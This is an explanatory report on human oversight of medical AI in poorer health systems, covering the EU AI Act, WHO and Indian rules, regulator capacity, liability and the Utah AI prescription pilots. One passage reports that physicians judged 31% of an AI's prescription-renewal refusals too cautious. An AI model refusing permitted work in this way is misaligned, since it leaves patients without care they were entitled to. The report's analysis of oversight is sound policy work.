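### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, defines human oversight in much more detail. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the software, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

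Article 14 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. The Act does not apply to Penda's clinics in Kenya, but AI Consult can illustrate what each ability would mean in practice:

| Ability under Article 14 | What it would mean for AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | An officer would need to notice when an alert fails to appear, as sometimes happened early in the rollout |
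| Remain aware of automation bias | Training could cover this, but ranking officers by their unresolved red alerts encourages them to comply |
| Interpret the output correctly | An officer would need to know that a green alert does not prove a treatment is right |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An officer can acknowledge a red alert and keep the original plan |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Someone would need a way to turn off faulty alerts safely |

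Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what a reviewer needs but does not specify a qualification, so a hospital could meet the requirement with a specialist for one product and a trained nurse for another.

Article 14 does not require someone to approve each output before it affects a patient. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A tuberculosis programme might therefore argue that its staff oversee the software if they understand its limits and can send someone with a low score for a sputum test. The argument would be stronger in a programme like the one in Manila, where a radiologist could overrule the software, than in one where nobody looks at low-scoring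 X-rays.

Article 14 also covers what people are able to do, but not how often they succeed. The doctors in Pakistan had several of the abilities it lists, since they had practised evaluating AI answers and were free to ignore them, yet errors planted in those answers still lowered their scores. To find out whether oversight worked, a regulator would have to test it with wrong outputs as well as inspect the design.

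These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices that need an outside assessment, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, medical software in the EU must still meet the existing law on medical devices.

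### Six questions compared

WHO's advice, India's rules and EU law answer the main questions about human review differently:

| Question | WHO's advice | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is software a medical device? | National regulators decide | When the manufacturer intends a medical purpose | When the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, under medical device law |
| Does this cover LLM advice to clinicians? | It should, if the product is for medical use | Very probably, if the product is for medical use | Usually, if the product is for medical use |
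| Must a human decide? | Humans should control medical decisions, with oversight that depends on risk | Not for every output | A person must be able to oversee and override high-risk AI, but need not approve every output |
| What qualifications does that person need? | Training in the AI's limits and in avoiding automation bias | The manufacturer names the intended users, and a lack of clinical training or specialist support can raise the risk class | Necessary competence, training and authority |
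| Who monitors and reports problems? | The manufacturer, with independent audits for LLMs in large-scale use | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with information from users |
| Who is liable for harm? | Developers, providers and deployers should share liability | Depends on general law, such as consumer protection law | Depends on product liability law and each country's rules on negligence |

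Liability is the least settled area. India's licensing rules set out what a manufacturer must do to sell its software, but an injured patient still needs a separate claim for compensation. The EU's revised product liability law, which explicitly covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes claims against manufacturers easier but does not settle how much blame belongs to a health worker who accepted bad advice from the software.

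Data protection laws sometimes add another human check. More than 100 countries have such laws, according to ITU, and these increasingly give people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. A patient denied a further test by software might be able to use this right to ask that a person decide. But few patients in a crowded screening tent would know about this right, or even that software had made the decision.

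### Regulators with too few reviewers

A law on human oversight has little effect if nobody can enforce it. WHO notes in its 2024 guidance that regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already under-resourced and overwhelmed by regulating medicines. Some countries have no dedicated regulator for medical devices. PATH warns that generative AI has advanced faster than the evidence, rules and skills that health systems need to use it responsibly.

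WHO rates national regulators on a four-level maturity scale. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, the system is developing and performs some essential functions. At level 3, it is stable and works well, and at level 4, it performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. WHO has mostly used the scale for medicines and vaccines, so a highly rated agency may still lack the skills to evaluate AI, such as finding out why software misreads X-rays from an old machine.

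Many regulators save work by relying on approvals from other countries. Suppose an agency has three reviewers, each with 220 working days a year, and receives 50 applications for medical software. If a full review takes 20 days, the agency needs 1,000 days but has only 660. If it instead accepts a trusted regulator's assessments and spends four days on each application checking the documents, it needs only 200.

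The agency could spend some of the time it saves on questions that a foreign regulator cannot answer. If organising a test on local patients takes 20 days of staff time, the agency could test 23 of the 50 products, assuming its reviewers had no other duties. WHO similarly suggests that regulators who rely on foreign decisions validate products a second time locally, starting with those that meet the greatest local needs.

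To test medical AI software, a regulator needs a collection of local images or records with reliable answers. WHO recommends keeping this test data hidden from developers, who could otherwise adjust their software to fit the test. Even a hidden collection becomes less useful if a company submits many versions and keeps the one with the best score. Countries with few specialists also find it hard to create the collection, because someone has to establish the right answer for each case.

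Regulators can share some of this work. HealthAI, a nonprofit in Geneva, runs a network in which regulators exchange knowledge about AI in health and information on safety problems. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes a joint effort by WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization, whose participants met in Singapore in March 2025. A regulator that learns an update has made a product less accurate could warn regulators in other countries before patients there are harmed. But each regulator still needs someone to collect data in its own country's clinics to know how the product performs there.

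A government without a capable regulator can still set conditions as a buyer. WHO points out that public contracts can require information about training data, quality assurance and external audits. A health ministry could also refuse to pay until the software passes a local test, or require the company to announce updates in advance. These conditions would not cover private clinics that buy their own software, or health workers who use a free chatbot.

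### A foreign approval in a country without radiologists

Relying on a foreign approval is riskier for AI than for a standard blood test, because how well the AI works depends partly on who uses it. WHO observes that AI in rich countries usually assists specialists, while in poorer countries it may provide specialist knowledge where there is no specialist. Approval in a rich country may therefore be weak evidence that the AI is safe in a poorer one.

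In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A foreign regulator approved it as an aid for radiologists after a study of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had pneumonia. The software alone found 85 of those cases and wrongly flagged 90 of the 900 patients without pneumonia. A radiologist also read every X-ray, found 10 of the 15 missed cases and cancelled 60 of the 90 false alarms.

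The company then sells the software to district hospitals in a country with very few radiologists. Clinical officers follow the result without being able to read the X-ray themselves. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 similar patients, first if the software is as accurate as before and then if older X-ray machines lower its sensitivity to 75% and its specificity to 85%:

| | Pneumonia cases missed | Patients wrongly flagged |
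|---|---|---|
| Abroad, with a radiologist | 5 | 30 |
| District hospital, same accuracy | 15 | 90 |
| District hospital, lower accuracy | 25 | 135 |

Because nobody is there to correct the software's mistakes, the number of missed cases triples even if its error rate stays the same. Its lower accuracy on local X-rays adds another 10 missed cases. Clinical officers might find some of these cases by listening to the patient's chest, but automation bias could lead them to dismiss what they hear when the software marks the X-ray as clear.

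A test on stored X-rays would reveal the loss of accuracy with fairly little work. With 200 X-rays from local patients with pneumonia, the regulator could estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within about 5 percentage points. It would also need X-rays from patients without pneumonia, perhaps another 200. If three radiologists each spent two minutes on every image, they would need 40 hours in total. Even a country with few radiologists might manage that, if its hospitals have kept suitable X-rays.

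However, this test would not show what happens when clinical officers use the software without a radiologist. For that, someone has to study patients in district hospitals and use a diagnosis that does not depend on the software. If the regulator accepts the foreign approval without either study, these checks remain:

| Check | Status after the foreign approval |
|---|---|
| Quality and security of the software | Done, if the hospitals receive the same version |
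| Accuracy on foreign patients | Done |
| Accuracy on local patients and X-ray machines | Not done |
| Safety when clinical officers use it without a radiologist | Not done |
| Access to antibiotics and oxygen for patients whom it flags | Not done |
| Review of later updates | Done abroad, but useful only if the local regulator learns of the changes |
| Reports of local errors | Not done, unless hospitals know whom to tell |
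| Compensation for injured local patients | Not done, unless local law gives them a claim they can enforce |

The regulator could approve the software for a few hospitals before completing every check, require a local study, and extend the approval if the results are good. It could also license the software only for hospitals where a radiologist reads the X-rays, as in the foreign study, but this would exclude most of the hospitals that wanted the software because they had no radiologist.

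## Should a human check always be required?

One way to require a human check is to reserve X-ray software for hospitals with a radiologist. Some writers on medical AI would drop the requirement where no expert is available and rely on a safety test instead. Others think most checks achieve little and institutions should carry the responsibility. The World Medical Association wants a physician to answer for every decision, while the US state of Utah is letting doctors check less as evidence accumulates.

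### Where no expert exists

Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that for many patients in poorer countries, the alternative to AI-assisted care is no care. If he is right, requiring a doctor to approve each output would leave these patients without care instead of making their care safer. Chris Zielinski, a reader of the piece, thinks a human should always manage AI, but asked what staffing benefit remains if a physician has to be present.

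Some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion from the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. They argue that governments must remove rules that unjustifiably keep people from useful technology. The right to health requires care to be both safe and accessible, so a rule that secures safety by denying access meets only one of these requirements. These scholars would still have humans oversee medical AI, but they would shift that duty from the clinician to the state, which would certify and regulate each product before anyone used it.

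Patients' safety would then depend on what the state tests, which the argument does not specify. To replace the clinician's check, the state would have to test how well the software works when its intended users have no specialist to correct them, and compare the results with the care that local patients get now. Comparing the software with a specialist would set a standard that existing care does not meet either.

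Testing a random sample of outputs takes far less of experts' time than approving every output. If experts find no dangerous errors in 3,000 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1 in 1,000. At three minutes per output, the test takes 150 hours, whereas approving a million outputs would take 50,000 hours. Experts would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major update.

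But many countries are also short of regulators. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) cites a finding that only seven African countries had drafted a national AI strategy by 2024 and that none had formal AI regulation in effect. Where there is no regulator, relying on regulation instead of a doctor's review would leave patients with no check on the AI.

The argument also relies on the assumption that the human in the loop has to be a medical expert. A health worker who cannot read an X-ray can still see that a patient is coughing blood and ask for a sputum test, even if the AI gives the X-ray a low score. This simpler check could remain even if expert review is no longer required.

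### Checks that exist mainly on paper

In *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reports on a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who describe human review of medical AI as more symbolic than protective. They argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single clinician could, and that a lone, supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. They also argue that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning the output properly. They add that in many poorer countries, oversight that needs a human to be continuously available is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

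A reviewer might miss the second kind of harm. Suppose software wrongly clears 20% of rural women but only 2% of everyone else, and rural women make up 5% of patients. A reviewer who sees 20 cases a day will see, on average, one rural woman a day and one wrongly cleared rural woman a week. Even a reviewer who catches each of these errors may never notice the pattern. An audit with separate figures for rural women would reveal it, so this is a reason to add audits rather than to stop reviewing cases.

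In Kenya, clinical officers rejected 40% of the unsafe red alerts that a panel reviewed, so the claim that checks are symbolic is too strong. But the officers also rejected good advice. If they had followed every alert, they would have acted on 17 more unsafe ones and 206 more safe ones. By that count, letting them refuse alerts was worthwhile only if following an unsafe alert did, on average, at least 12 times as much harm as following a safe one did good. That is possible, because one wrong drug can kill a patient and much good advice makes little difference.

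*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* says that clinicians may also reject correct advice and accept wrong advice that fits what they already believe. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that AI alone can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people with access to the same AI, but cautions that such tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. They also leave out examining the patient, where a human check may help most.

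Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input to a discussion about the patient. They also propose that communities govern the systems, with the power to suspend harmful ones, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The discussion would take clinicians' time. A hospital team might manage it on a ward round, but a clinical officer working alone has 11 minutes per patient and nobody to discuss the case with.

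A community board would need paid members, figures on the software's errors and an adviser who can interpret them. The ministry or donor that buys the software could write this budget and the board's power to suspend the software into the purchase contract. If the supplier paid the board directly, members might hesitate to act against the supplier. The board would also need to know what would replace a suspended system, because a tuberculosis programme that went back to asking about coughs could miss more patients than the software did.

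Making institutions liable also costs money, through insurance premiums or higher software prices. A large company can absorb the cost, but a small charity clinic might decide not to use the tool. A government could reduce the problem by requiring the supplier to carry insurance that covers the clinic, or by paying into a compensation fund.

### A physician who answers for the decision

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician in the loop". Under this requirement, a licensed physician, not just any user, must review every AI output before it affects a patient's care, and must keep final authority. The arguments for this are based on consent, context and accountability.

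Patients cannot consent to the use of software they do not know about. Brown and Yamoah argue that patients in Tanzanian tuberculosis screening are not told that software has classified their X-ray, and have no formal way to request a human check. They found a similar gap in Zambian screening programmes and Ghanaian health chatbots. A clinician can explain the software's part in the decision and respond if the patient objects.

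Clinicians also have information that the software lacks, such as which drugs the pharmacy has run out of. Participants in the interview study *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* stressed that software that is highly accurate in tests can fail in a real clinic. They wanted local experts to review the predictions because developers often train models on data from rich countries.

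Accountability is perhaps the most persuasive of the three arguments for requiring a human check. Zielinski points out that a patient can seek redress when a human makes a diagnostic error, but AI cannot take moral or legal responsibility. Somebody has to explain what happened, apologise and make sure it does not happen again.

In countries with few physicians, however, the World Medical Association's rule would forbid much of what clinics now do. Penda's clinical officers are not physicians, so their review of AI Consult's advice would not satisfy the rule. If each community health worker in Rwanda asked an LLM one question per working day, and a physician spent three minutes reviewing each answer, the reviews would take 720,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 400 physicians.

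The statement is less strict elsewhere. Its preamble says AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a physician to review every output. It also gives patients a right to refuse AI and ask for a human assessment only "where feasible". In a screening tent without a radiologist, a patient who refuses the software may get no reading.

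Brown and Yamoah propose a less demanding rule, under which a patient or clinician could ask for human review of an output before anyone acts on it. If 2% of 10,000 people asked, the reviews would take 10 hours. But a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared has little reason to ask, and people with more education would probably ask more often. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses and call for research on whether poorly resourced facilities could provide such a review.

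### Who should carry the blame

Holding one clinician responsible for an error can be unfair if they had no realistic way to detect it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's result could lead to a needless biopsy. Overruling it means extra paperwork and, if the AI was right, a delayed cancer diagnosis and possible liability.

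*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". The clinician absorbs the blame for a failure that began in the software, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The paper warns that patients can become scapegoats too.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the fear of blame is reasonable. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports a US study in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not involve AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the figure to 48.8%. A clinician who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept doubtful advice, which weakens the check. A Kenyan court might treat a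 clinical officer differently.

A health system can make a nurse responsible for explaining a decision to the patient and reporting any error without treating her as deserving punishment or owing compensation. Blaming her is fair only if she could have done better. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. If her employer provided none of these, it deserves most of the blame.

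Utah's draft law on clinical AI, posted in November 2026, takes a similar approach. It presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer can rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Unlike a complete exemption, this keeps some pressure on clinicians to look for detectable errors. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer.

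Courts in a poorer country would have to decide what a reasonable nurse could detect, given her training and the number of patients waiting. If they held her to a specialist's standard, the presumption would give her little protection.

The Utah draft is harsher on whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the controllers, including anyone with the practical ability to switch the system off. In a poorer country, such a rule would spare patients having to sue a company abroad. It could also leave a small hospital paying for the company's mistake, unless it could recover the money.

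In its statement, the World Medical Association gives the physician final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment but asks for legal liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role. These positions are compatible if final responsibility means answering for the decision, but a court or an employer could easily take it to mean accepting the blame.

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes oversight by national bodies, by the hospital and by the clinician in the room. Where the first two are weak, the person in the room has to do more of the oversight. In poorer countries, that person is often a worker with less training than the clinician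 the developers had in mind.

### Less review as evidence accumulates

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with a phone and answer questions, and the AI proposes a treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how doctors' review is to shrink in three stages. The last column adds an estimate of the doctors' time, at three minutes per review:

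| Patients | Review by physicians | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 10 hours |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 20 hours |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | 5 hours per 1,000 patients, plus the escalations and side effects |

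Nolla's 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the AI and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

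This plan uses doctors' time where least is known about the AI, but 100 patients reveal little about rare harm. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance in the first 500. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne, which Nolla chose partly because the risk is low. For malaria or newborn infections, a programme would need to review many more cases before reducing its checks.

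Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion may approve it out of automation bias. The result can also depend on how the company counts disagreements. In Utah's earlier pilot, Doctronic's AI renewed existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. Doctronic would therefore have met a 95% target only if the second physician's approvals counted.

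The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and the company said it could adjust the system to approve more. If it does, results from the old version will be weaker evidence about the new one, so physicians should check more cases again for a while, and any plan to reduce review should allow for this.

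The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the renewal pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for the pilot to be suspended. Nonalgorithmic explains that under the state's draft law, checking only a sample of outputs does not count as "meaningful review", and neither does checking outputs after they reach the patient. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

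### What a clinic without physicians could copy

A clinic without physicians could copy the limited list of treatments, the stages, and the conditions for moving between stages. The first 500 patients would take about 30 hours of doctors' time, which a district doctor could provide remotely or over a few visits. Several clinics with the same software and similar patients could share the work.

The clinic could not safely copy the first stage for urgent illnesses, because a child with a high fever cannot wait for two physicians the way someone with acne can. It could instead run the software at first without showing its advice to health workers, who would treat patients as usual. A doctor would later compare the AI's advice with what the workers did.

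Nolla's patients can also message a physician at any time, while a rural clinic may have to rely on a phone line to the nearest hospital. The condition that no serious adverse events occur is useful only if someone looks for them. A patient who gets worse may go to another clinic or die at home, so staff would need to phone or visit a random sample of patients, including those who seemed well.

Clinics also need a record of what the AI advised. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard log of AI outputs for both rich and poor health systems. A shared log would let a remote reviewer compare clinics and notice if one was getting unusual advice.

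For later monitoring, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, recommends that clinicians investigate flagged cases and track overall quality instead of approving every response. This suits a clinic with few reviewers if they also sample unflagged cases. An outside body, such as the health ministry, should decide when review can be reduced, because the clinic and the company both save money from reducing it.

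### Compared with which care?

Opponents of a required human check compare AI under a weak check with the care patients get now, while supporters tend to compare the same AI with AI under a careful, well-funded check. Both sides can be right about the same tool because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

Suppose AI with a hurried check by the local health worker leads to 80 serious errors per 1,000 patients, and AI with review by paid remote doctors leads to 50. The weak check costs $0.50 per patient, including the software, and the funded one costs $2. A ministry with $10,000 can therefore reach 20,000 patients with the first or 5,000 with the second, and everyone else continues to get the usual care. The better choice depends on how many serious errors occur in usual care:

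| Serious errors per 1,000 patients in usual care | Errors prevented by AI with a weak check | Errors prevented by AI with a funded check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 250 |
| 90 | 200 | 200 |
| 85 | 100 | 175 |
| 75 | −100 (100 more errors) | 125 |

The weak check reaches four times as many patients, so it prevents more errors if usual care is poor but does more harm if usual care is better than the weakly checked AI.

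Vota's description of the choice as AI or no care fits a tuberculosis screening tent better than a clinic like Penda's. Without software or a radiologist, the tent's staff would mostly ask about symptoms, which misses many cases. At Penda, patients without AI Consult still saw a trained clinical officer with access to a laboratory, and the trial could not establish that adding the tool improved patients' health.

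A funded check can also do worse than the example assumes. In Rwanda, fewer patients attended their eye referral when they had to wait for a human to grade their photographs. Remote doctors who answer after the patient has left may prevent fewer errors than a less skilled reviewer in the room.

Even where the weak check is the better use of a small budget, it is still worth comparing with the funded one to see what patients are missing. In the example, moving 1,000 patients from the weak check to the funded one would cost $1,500 and prevent 30 serious errors, or $50 per error prevented. A ministry that never makes this comparison could leave rural patients with the cheaper check long after it could afford the better one.

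None of the Kenyan, Nigerian, Rwandan or Tanzanian trials compared all three of usual care, AI checked by the local worker, and AI checked by an expert. A trial that randomised clinics among the three could measure both the effect of adding AI with a local check and the effect of having an expert do the check instead, if it counted the patients lost to delay as well as the errors that each check caught.
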